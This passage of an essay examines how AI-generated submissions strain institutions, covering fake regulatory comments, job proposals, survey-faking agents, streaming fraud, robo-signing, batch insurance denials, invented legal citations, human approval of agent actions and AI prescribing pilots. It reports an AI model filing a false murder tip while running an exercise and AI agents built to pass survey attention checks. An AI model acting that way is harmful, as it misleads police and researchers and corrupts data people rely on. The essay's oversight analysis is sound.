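The harm fake comments do depends on what the agency uses comments for. Officials are supposed to weigh arguments, not count how many people make them, so a million copies of one argument should add only reading time. In practice, people do count comments. The Attorney General's report concluded that many of the fakes had given the FCC "cover" for the repeal. The fakes also buried more than four million comments that were apparently real.

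When writing takes little effort, employers have a different problem, because they used the effort of writing as information about applicants. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how effort can signal ability. Suppose able workers find it easier than others to write a good, specific application letter. If employers offer higher wages to people who write one, able workers will find it worth the effort and many less able workers will not, so employers can learn something about ability from the letter. This stops working if everybody can produce the same letter without effort.

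Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this with data from Freelancer.com, where programmers write a short proposal for each job and name a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. More tailored proposals also took more effort, and the workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job successfully.

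After language models spread, employers on one job platform became much less willing to pay for tailored proposals, and a tailored proposal no longer predicted a successful job. The platform introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Among proposals written with it, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information at all. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they were hired less often once employers had little except price to judge by. The total economic loss was only about 1%, because employers saved on wages roughly what they lost in quality. In the simulation, employers find no substitute for the proposals, so an employer who set a short paid test, for example,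 would probably do better.

### Reports that somebody has to check

Some recipients have to investigate what people send them. Many software projects invite outsiders to report security flaws, and some pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for real ones. A maintainer must check each report, which can take far longer than writing it. If a check takes an hour and one report in five is real, the project spends five hours for each real flaw, but that rises to fifty hours if language models produce so many plausible but false reports that only one in fifty is real. The volunteers who maintain curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices, complained of many such false reports.

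Even accurate reports can overwhelm maintainers. A maintainer can close a false report after checking it, but a real one also needs a repair. If AI models find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them, the backlog grows, and each report in it describes a weakness that an attacker could use.

Courts have even less freedom to ignore what they receive. Someone who sued without a lawyer used to have to work out what to write, and many people gave up. A language model can now draft a claim, a motion and an appeal in an afternoon at almost no cost. Judges have complained most about filings that cite invented cases, but filings without errors also take up time. A clerk has to process each one, a judge has to read it, and the opponent, who may be paying a lawyer by the hour, usually has to answer or risk losing by default.

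Police tip lines also depend on the effort it takes to send a tip, although a 2026 case involved only one message. On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, suggesting that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after it was submitted.

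Detectives can usually assume that a person who takes the trouble to report a tip about a murder knows something, is mistaken or is lying. They can question that person, and the law punishes deliberate lies to the police. This tip came from a program completing an exercise, so there was no witness to question and apparently nobody who meant to deceive. The spam filter prevented any harm this time, but a filter handling thousands of well-written false tips would be more likely to let some through or discard a real one.

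### Who was shut out before?

A large number of submissions is not in itself an abuse. The effort of making a submission deterred some people with nothing useful to offer, but also people who were busy, ill, badly educated or writing in a second language. A tenant with a good claim against a landlord may have no money for a lawyer and no idea how to draft a complaint. If an AI model helps 10,000 such tenants sue, the courts will be busier because more people are using a right they already had. The same right to be heard applies when a model helps citizens who have sound objections to a new regulation but can't write in the style officials expect.

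Galdin and Silbert's results give this argument some support. They estimate a correlation of 0.55 between how well a worker's proposal fitted the job and how able the worker was. That is strong for a signal of this kind, but proposals still accounted for only about 30% of the differences in ability. Many good programmers must have lost jobs because they wrote poor proposals. On average, though, proposals helped abler workers, and employers in the simulated market without them were worse at picking good workers. Easier access for people who write badly therefore left able people who write well worse off.

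The argument is weakest when no real person is behind the extra submissions. The FCC's 18 million fake comments, for example, did not give a voice to people whom the old procedure had excluded. An institution can't tell from the number of submissions, or from how well they are written, whether they come from real people. For a comment or a court claim, it matters whether a real person is behind it and wants it sent. This matters less for a report of a software flaw, because a real flaw is worth knowing about whoever or whatever found it.

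### Fees, names and closed doors

Institutions have mostly tried to make submissions expensive again, to find out who is sending them, or to stop accepting them.

A fee makes people spend money where they once had to spend effort. A charge of £1 per message would be a small nuisance to someone who sends one but would ruin someone who sends a million. Wikimedia charges only its heaviest users, and has signed paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. The essay *Mining the commons* accepts that charging seems a sensible way to recover costs, but compares it to the enclosure of common land, in which private owners fenced off what everyone had shared. The comparison is a little harsh, because Wikimedia's pages remain free to read. The deals also depend on companies choosing to pay for something their crawlers could take anyway. Courts have charged fees for centuries, but they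 commonly waive them for people who cannot afford to pay, who often have no lawyer either. A fee high enough to discourage a flood of weak claims would also keep out tenants who could not afford it.

Wikimedia has also tried to identify its automated visitors. In March 2026, *Add support for new global API limits* (Tweed, 2026) announced new limits on requests that programs make through Wikimedia's official data channels. About a third of these requests came from unidentified sources. Anonymous programs would get a low limit, those that identified themselves a higher one, and bots approved by Wikipedia's volunteers no limit. Unlike a uniform cap, which encourages everyone to use several names, this system gives honest operators a reason to use one.

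The scheme still relies on Wikimedia noticing the operators who don't cooperate. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that the foundation counted many visits in May and June 2025 as human until it improved its detection and found that they came from bots designed to avoid it. The new limits were due to be in place by April 2026, a month before the outage that OpenAI's agents may have helped to cause. Tweed's announcement does not mention the query service that failed, so the outage does not prove that the limits were useless. But if Wikimedia needed an investigation to recognise agents from OpenAI, a large company with a reputation to protect, it will find less scrupulous operators even harder to identify.

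In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the curl project, ended its cash rewards for flaw reports, though the project continued to accept reports without payment. This removed the incentive for people who sent in machine-written guesses in the hope of a payout, but also for some skilled researchers who look for flaws for a living. The project can't easily tell how many real flaws it will now hear about later or not at all.

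An employer can stop reading cover letters and set a test instead, but other institutions have less freedom to change what they accept. A US agency generally has to invite comments before it changes a rule, and a court has to accept a valid claim from a person with no lawyer. The Philadelphia police could not block false tips on their website without also blocking witnesses.

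## What do clicks, views and survey answers measure if no person is there?

Courts and software projects have to read what people send them, while advertisers, music services and pollsters mostly count it. They want to know how many people watched an advertisement, enjoyed a song or support a candidate. They can't observe everyone, so they count what a person normally leaves behind, such as a click, a play or a completed form.

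Counts of views and plays were never exact measures of attention, because people leave the room during advertisements and let music play in empty kitchens. The error was limited because one person can produce only so many plays in a day, but a bot can produce as many as its owner likes without anyone listening.

### Advertisements that nobody saw

Website owners earn money by showing advertisements, and the amount generally depends on how many users click or view them, according to *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, a 2018 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice. Intermediaries usually arrange the deal, so the advertiser pays based on the reported number of clicks or views, without seeing the page or the viewer.

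Between September 2014 and December 2016, Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian who called himself the "king of fraud", ran a scheme known as Methbot that faked advertisement views. Other advertising networks paid his company to place advertisements, mostly videos, on websites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, he instead rented more than 2,000 servers, programmed them to load the advertisements on blank pages, and made their traffic look as if it came from people at home. The scheme used more than 765,000 internet addresses and passed off the blank pages as those of more than 6,000 real publishers, including The New York Times.

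Companies paid more than $7 million for these views, and Zhukov kept more than $4.8 million of it. In May 2021, a jury convicted him of wire fraud, money laundering and conspiracy to commit both. That November, a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million.

The 2018 indictment also covered a second scheme, called 3ve, which allegedly used 1.7 million computers infected with malware. Hidden browsers on these computers loaded advertisements without the owners' knowledge. Prosecutors said the scheme cost businesses more than $29 million.

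The U.S. Department of Justice said the Methbot scheme produced "billions" of false views. If that means at least two billion, each view earned no more than about a third of a cent. Investigating a view would cost more than it is worth, so advertisers depend on automated checks and on the honesty of the companies that report the numbers. Fraud law worked better than the checks against Methbot. Zhukov had sold the views as human and knew they were not, so prosecutors did not need to consider what a bot knew or intended.

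### AI songs with automated listeners

Most music streaming services pay royalties from a shared pool, in proportion to plays. Suppose a service distributes $1 million for 250 million plays, five million of them by bots. The bots' owner collects $20,000. The service pays out $1 million either way, so the other musicians lose that money, and the service has less reason than an advertiser to look for fraud.

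Michael Smith, of Cornelius, North Carolina, collected more than $8 million from music streaming services. From 2017 to 2024, he used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs and bots to play them billions of times, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that he ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time. In one month of 2023 they produced 80.9 million plays, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). If 10,000 accounts shared those plays equally, each played about 270 songs a day, which is more than 13 hours of listening at three minutes a song.

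In this case, AI generated the songs and simpler programs played them. According to The Washington Times (2026), prosecutors said the services would have noticed an abnormal number of plays of a single song, so Smith needed a huge catalogue. Looking for abnormal plays of one song is sensible as long as songs take people time to write. No human songwriter could have written enough songs for such a catalogue, so the check also assumed that people were writing the music.

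Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. On October 6, 2026, a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) describes the case as the first criminal case of its kind. Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026) reports that prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, but that the industry welcomed any prison term as a deterrent. Because the forfeiture roughly equals what he took, the prison term is most of his actual punishment for about seven years of fraud.

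### Who answered the survey?

Many academic studies and some political polls pay people small sums to fill in online surveys. Researchers have long worried that participants click through without reading, so they include attention checks, questions that anyone who reads them will get right. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that these checks were designed to catch inattentive or confused people, and that language models can reliably follow complicated instructions.

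In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested how badly attention checks fail. He built an AI agent that completes surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini. In each trial, the agent played an invented person with a given age, race, education, income and home state, and it kept track of its earlier answers. Westwood ran each main experiment 300 times, with a new invented person each time. Across twenty attention checks, the agent failed ten of 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

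The agent's answers were also consistent with one another. Invented people with higher incomes reported higher rents. Those over 65 reported about three children on average but no hours at children's sports events, presumably because the children had grown up. The agent did name 75% of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically good for a typical person. But Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that "a coherent response is a human response".

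Westwood also looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) gives the cost as five cents an answer, so 52 would cost $2.60.

This result depends more on the closeness of the polls than on AI. Reversing a lead takes slightly more false answers than the number of respondents by which the candidate leads. A one-point lead among 1,600 respondents is 16 people, so 17 false answers would reverse it, whether they came from people or AI agents. Leads that small can also arise by chance, but pushing the new leader beyond the margin of error would have taken only 55 to 97 fake answers.

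Survey researchers objected mainly that completing a survey is easier than getting into one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish an agent that fills in a form when somebody gives it the link from one that joins a survey company's panel, builds up a believable history and avoids the company's checks for months. Westwood had shown only the first. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code needed to verify the results, though withholding it seems a reasonable precaution with a tool for faking surveys. One of the critics works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it. PNAS, the journal that published Westwood's study, rejected their letter.

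Prolific then paid for its own study. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, which suggested that they came from old-fashioned bots rather than AI agents. Westwood replied that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detection tool. Critics had made much the same complaint about access to Westwood's code.

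The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, because they first tried their tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. Many of these people failed some of the tests, so the researchers kept only the five that worked best. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, while every commercial AI agent with simple instructions failed at least one. The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms. The share of respondents who failed was 6% on Prolific, 20% on Qualtrics' panel and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

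If all agents fail and 2.4% of people also do, a 6% failure rate means that about 4% of respondents are agents, and a 41% rate means that about 40% are. These estimates are rough because the platform samples had between 76 and 205 respondents, and a person who pastes in an answer from elsewhere may fail too. The gap between Prolific and the in-person group could also be due to chance. Still, the main finding is that a researcher's choice of platform matters a great deal, which an average across platforms would hide.

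One expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that Zhang and colleagues never caught. The agent took 22.5 minutes to finish a survey that took people 8.2, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that undetected agents of this quality are probably rare, which is convincing if the motive is to earn money from surveys, but less so if it is to change the result. Fifty-two answers would cost $324, which a political campaign or a foreign government could easily afford. The main obstacle would be getting 52 accounts into the same poll.

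Proof that a human answered a survey would not solve the whole problem either. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found a worldwide trade in filling in surveys for money. Many answers that looked automated came from people abroad who spoke little English and were not among those the researchers wanted to ask.

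### When nobody is cheating

Suppose the woman who sent an AI agent to buy concert tickets now wants a winter coat. Her agent opens pages at twenty shops and review sites, and many of the pages load advertisements that she never sees. If the sites' systems count those as views, advertisers pay for human attention they did not get, as Zhukov's victims did. But she, the agent's developer and the websites have not lied to anyone, so there is no fraud to prosecute.

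An advertising network that recognises the agent can leave its visits out of the count. The advertiser then stops paying for those visits, and the website serves the pages without earning anything from their advertisements. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced tools in November 2026 that let site owners see visits by personal agents and control their access. Some owners will probably use these tools to block agents. Amazon, which sells advertising on its shopping pages, is already in a legal dispute with the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops there for customers.

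Tests of sponsored products that Cheong and colleagues cite suggest that advertisements may still affect what the agent buys. An advertiser might be willing to pay for that influence, but a count of views measures it poorly, because a page layout designed to catch a shopper's eye may affect an agent differently or not at all.

Advertisers can avoid much of the problem by paying only for sales, which bring in money whether a person or an agent clicked. This works well for products such as coats, but not for advertisements meant to make people remember a brand, or for news sites whose readers rarely buy anything.

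Survey participants can also use AI honestly. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a small trial in which 45% of participants from Prolific tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have asked a model for an opinion and others may have asked it to tidy up their own, but the record of copying looks the same in both cases. A participant who writes badly and gets help with the wording still reports a real view, though the researcher can no longer learn much from how it is written.

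### How much web traffic is automated?

The best current estimate is that software makes 57.5% of requests to web content worldwide. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, gave that figure in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). According to IBM's *The web's top user?*, Prince had not expected bots to overtake people until 2027. Cloudflare can measure this share better than most because so many sites are its customers. It also sells tools for seeing automated visitors, blocking them and charging them for access, according to its *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), so a high number is good for its business.

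Other companies with similar interests give similar estimates. The *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) from Imperva, which sells bot protection, puts the automated share at 53% in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. Imperva's owner, Thales (2026), classes 40% of all traffic as "bad" bots and 13% as harmless ones. Human Security, which also sells bot detection, found that automated traffic grew by about 23% during 2025 and human traffic by about 3%, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). If both kept growing at those rates, Imperva's 53% would become about 57% a year later, close to Cloudflare's figure.

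Bots' share of requests can be much larger than their share of visitors. If nine people open five pages each and one crawler opens 61, software makes 57.5% of the requests but is only one of the ten visitors. Most of these bots are not AI agents carrying out tasks for people. Agents made up a tiny percentage of the traffic that Human Security observed in 2025, although Tech Times' headline credits "agentic AI" with the increase. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for training AI models, according to its *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026).

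Advertising networks can easily ignore crawlers that identify themselves, so the 57.5% does not mean that most advertising views are fake. Advertisers lose money to the bots that pass for people, which such counts are likely to miss.

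## Does a signature or an approval show that a person looked?

A single view of an advertisement is weak evidence that anybody paid attention, and advertisers pay very little for it. People trust a signature much more. A judge may let a lender take a house because an employee signed a statement about the loan, and an insurer may refuse to pay for a blood test because a doctor signed the refusal. In most of the cases below, a real person signed their own name but had hardly looked at the document, so even a perfect test for telling people from software would not have caught the problem.

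### What a signature is for

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the standard account of why legal formalities matter in his article *Consideration and Form* (1941). *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter in a CALI law-school textbook, summarises it. A formality provides evidence that an agreement exists and makes people stop and think before they bind themselves. It also gives them a recognised way to make a promise legally enforceable, which Fuller called the channeling function. Fuller quoted the German jurist Rudolf von Jhering, who compared legal form to the stamp on a coin, which saves people from having to test the metal.

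A person who signs one letter with a pen performs all of these functions at once, but software can separate them. Electronic signing preserves most of the evidentiary function. The system can record the account, the time and the exact version of the document, which is more than ink records. But this shows only which account signed, and linking an account to a person is a separate problem that banks know well. Electronic signing fully preserves the channeling function, since a court can recognise a signed deed whether the signer spent an hour on it or a fifth of a second.

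Someone who signs fifty documents with one click pauses to think at most once, and nobody who later receives one of them can tell it from a document signed individually.

Fuller had promises in mind, and a person who signs a promise without reading it mainly puts himself at risk. But many signatures also vouch for a fact. A person who signs an *affidavit*, a sworn written statement, assures a court that he knows its contents to be true. A doctor who signs the refusal of a claim assures the patient that a doctor considered it. If the signer never looked, the assurance is false, and the harm falls on someone else.

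### Thousands of signatures a month

In many US states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. The lender usually proves the debt with an affidavit from an employee who claims personal knowledge of the loan. Many homeowners never contest the case, so the judge has little other evidence.

After the housing crash of 2008, lenders had far more foreclosure cases than their staff could read. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified in June 2010 that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that collected the testimony, notes that neither he nor his team verified the information. At 10,000 a month, he had "barely a minute per case", according to a Washington Post article quoted in Popik's *Robosigning (Robosigner)*. Newspapers called the practice "robo-signing".

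Beth Ann Cottrell, who signed for Chase, testified that she had no personal knowledge of her own but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". The rules required a notary to be present when Stephan signed, but he signed without one. A second human check adds little protection if the same backlog weakens it too.

Stephan's employer, by then renamed Ally Financial, halted evictions in 23 states after his admission, according to the ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. In July 2011, ProPublica reported that GMAC was still relying on documents Stephan had signed. The largest mortgage companies settled with the federal government and nearly every state in 2012. Most of the borrowers had probably missed payments, so the affidavits were often right about the main fact. A signer who read them carefully would have helped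 the minority of borrowers whose lender had the wrong amount or no proof that it owned the loan.

Stephan's team was overwhelmed by paper, whereas the health insurer Cigna set out to make refusing claims cheap. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Former executives told ProPublica for a 2023 investigation that processing a refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often paid small claims without checking them. The cost of a doctor's time unintentionally protected patients with small claims.

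Cigna's PXDX system checks whether the diagnosis on each claim is one that Cigna accepts for the treatment. It sends the mismatches to doctors, who refuse them in batches with an electronic signature. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who put the pace at 50 claims in ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000.

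The 300,000 refusals therefore took doctors about 100 hours in total. According to a later ProPublica article, reposted by the campaign group PNHP, Cigna's dashboards allowed four minutes to decide whether to approve a treatment in advance, and doctors complained that this was too short. At four minutes each, the refusals would have taken 20,000 hours.

Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. Dopke's signature was on the refusal. A second Cigna doctor upheld it because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal. At that rate, a doctor might never have opened the file for about 285,000 of 300,000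 refused claims.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that patients had already received the care. Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, argued that it only identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. He may be right about many of them, since a good list could easily be more accurate than a tired doctor. But if the list alone determines which claims are refused, the doctor's signature misleads patients into thinking that a doctor decided.

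Patients sued in 2023. In March 2025, federal judge Dale Drozd let some of their claims proceed, because Cigna's own rules require a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, Courthouse News reports. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed that August, shows they were still taking testimony. The court has not yet decided whether 1.2 seconds counts as a review.

### Lawyers and invented cases

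A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with names and quotations, and some lawyers have signed filings that cite them.

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material faked by AI. It listed 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. The list has grown by about five cases a day during 2026. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate, so the growth could come from more use of AI, better detection or less care.

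The total also overstates the number of careless lawyers. In the entries from late April and early May 2026, more than half of the filers had no lawyer, and most of those received only a warning. But Charlotin also lists people whose signatures carry more weight than a lawyer's. Georgia's supreme court vacated a trial court's order and barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, in a case where the database lists both the prosecutor and a judge as sources of false citations. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on decisions that did not exist.

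Lawyers were typically fined $1,000 to $2,500 in those weeks, but Alabama's supreme court ordered one lawyer to pay $17,200 and referred the matter to the bar. Lawyers who buy specialist products still need to check the results. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time.

### Is it enough that somebody answers for the document?

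A signature can arguably serve its purpose even if the signer never reads the document. Courts generally hold people to contracts they signed unread. A chief executive signs accounts that other people prepared, and investors want the signature because it gives them someone to blame. On this view, the signer may read every line, trust an assistant or sign without checking, as long as the signer is held responsible for any mistakes.

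The court cases over invented citations support part of this reply. Judges did not need to ask what a language model knew or intended, because the signature identified a person who could lose their licence. That makes these cases much easier to decide than most cases in which an AI agent causes harm.

But the threat of punishment only makes signers careful if somebody finds the errors. An opposing lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and gains from exposing a false one. A patient whose claim Cigna refuses has to spend months on an appeal over a few hundred dollars. A homeowner who has stopped opening the lender's letters won't discover that Stephan signed without a notary. An unread signature is therefore much more dangerous in a letter to someone who won't contest it than in a lawsuit with a lawyer on each side, where it is fairly safe.

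The average penalty also has to exceed what the signer saves. Suppose a lawyer saves two hours, worth $600, by not checking the citations in a brief, and one unchecked brief in fifty leads to a fine of $2,500. The average fine is $50 per brief, so not checking saves the lawyer money. Embarrassment, lost clients and the risk of suspension are worse than fines and presumably keep most lawyers careful, but they don't deter everyone. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* finds that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training.

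The UNC Law Library reports that one state has amended its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The requirement makes fake citations harder to excuse, but a lawyer can still sign the verification without reading it or the brief.

The reply seems right for a contract or a set of accounts, because the other side mainly wants someone to be bound, and money can usually repair the damage. The reply is much weaker for an affidavit or a medical refusal, because the judge and the patient relied on what the signer was supposed to know. Punishing Stephan afterwards would not have helped the judge determine whether the debt was real.

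### Approving an agent's steps

Many AI agents ask the user to click to approve a risky action before they take it. This is meant to put a person back in the process. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, worked this way by default for most users until August 2026.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of whether they read the prompts, because attentive users would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were harmless.

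Anthropic therefore paid for a direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 professional testers use Claude Code on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Psychologists use the term *habituation* for this gradual weakening of people's response to a signal that keeps turning out not to matter. Researchers had seen it in computer security long before AI agents. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that people's visual processing of a security warning dropped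 sharply the second time they saw it, but dropped less if the warning's appearance changed.

Habituation can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain why 83% of testers approved a dangerous command near the start. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have trusted the agent or not cared, since the code was not their own. Part of the fall may also not reflect any change in behavior, because people who approve everything immediately get through fifty prompts sooner than people who read them.

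Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it sells the agent and was about to stop asking users for permission by default. Developers protecting their own work might do better than paid testers, but they would have to do several times better to match the automated check. Many developers had already switched off the permission prompts themselves, and a quarter of interactive sessions began without them.

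Keeping the human check alongside the automated one would have helped very little in this test. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode had let through, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

People do seem to look at some of the requests they review. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of them probably want something done differently, so the rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it does suggest that they read the plan. A plan comes up once per task, is written in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has a view about. An approval is likely to mean more if the agent rarely asks for one and the person can answer the question. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

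### Who takes the blame for an approval?

If a user approves a command that turns out to delete a company's customer records, the log will contain the user's name, the time and the word "approved". That record still fully provides the evidence Fuller described, but if Anthropic's testers are typical, the user had about a one in seven chance of noticing the danger.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in highly automated systems, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even when that person had little real control.

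Cigna and GMAC fit this description fairly well. The names on the letters and affidavits belonged to Dopke and Stephan, but their employers set the workload. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PXDX cases, and a doctor who opened every file would have looked very slow. An approval from someone with no time, information or authority to refuse mostly protects whoever designed the process. The description fits most of the lawyers less well. A lawyer decides how long to spend on a brief and can look up every case in it, so the lawyer being blamed could have prevented the mistake.

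Article 14 of the EU's AI Act tries to address this by requiring developers to build high-risk AI systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and to override or stop it. Developers must also help them stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other bodily features, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

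These duties do not apply yet. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* explains that the EU has delayed obligations for high-risk systems, including human oversight. A regulation published in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. These systems include AI that employers, schools, lenders and police use to make decisions about people. The rules for some other high-risk systems start in 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. An agent that edits code or buys concert tickets will generally fall outside the high-risk rules.

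Article 14 is better than a bare signature requirement because the overseer must be able to understand and stop the system. However, it sets no minimum time per decision and no share of errors that the overseer must catch. A company could train its reviewers well, give them a stop button, and then send them more cases than they can read. Regulators and courts would have to decide after 2027 whether that is "effective" oversight. An obvious test would be to plant known errors among the cases, as the vendor did with Anthropic's testers.

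### Reviewing fewer cases

Prescriptions normally need the approval of a licensed professional, but Utah is trying a different approach. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients upload photographs of their faces and answer questions about their health. The system refers severe cases to a human doctor.

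KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that doctors review each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For roughly the next 400 or 500 patients (reports differ), the AI issues the prescription and a doctor reviews it afterwards. After that, doctors check only a weekly sample, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

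Cigna kept a doctor's signature on every refusal but cut the doctor's review to about a second. Utah is openly reducing the number of cases that doctors review. A doctor with twenty cases a week can read all of them, so the review could mean more even though it covers fewer cases. Acne cream is also a sensible place to start, because a mistake is usually mild and a doctor can correct it a week later, while a court would find it harder to return a house.

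Sampling catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in twenty, the first 100 patients will almost certainly include several of these mistakes. If the rate is one in a thousand, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 patients will include none, and the doctors will relax their checks without having seen the problem. Nolla says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which should help if those cases resembled real patients.

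In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Doctors must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% at random after that, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Over the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. For the rest, they asked for more information, but a second doctor usually thought the request unnecessary.

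These doctors questioned about one renewal in 11, while Claude Code's users rejected about one prompt in 33. The comparison is rough, because the doctors' sample was small and nobody knows how many of the renewals or prompts should have been refused. But doctors who question that many renewals are probably reading them, even if they question too many.

In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state continued the program and involved members of the board in planning the acne pilot.

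In the final stage of that pilot, a doctor may never look at a patient's case, so the state settled in advance who is responsible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. It also forbids the company from using its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. A patient who sues may still have to prove that Nolla did something wrong, but the company can't blame a doctor for approving a prescription without looking at it.

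## Who has agreed when an agent clicks "I accept"?

Utah settled responsibility with Nolla in advance, but nobody does this before the ticket buyer's agent ticks the box beside the seller's terms. Either the buyer has agreed to those terms or nobody has.

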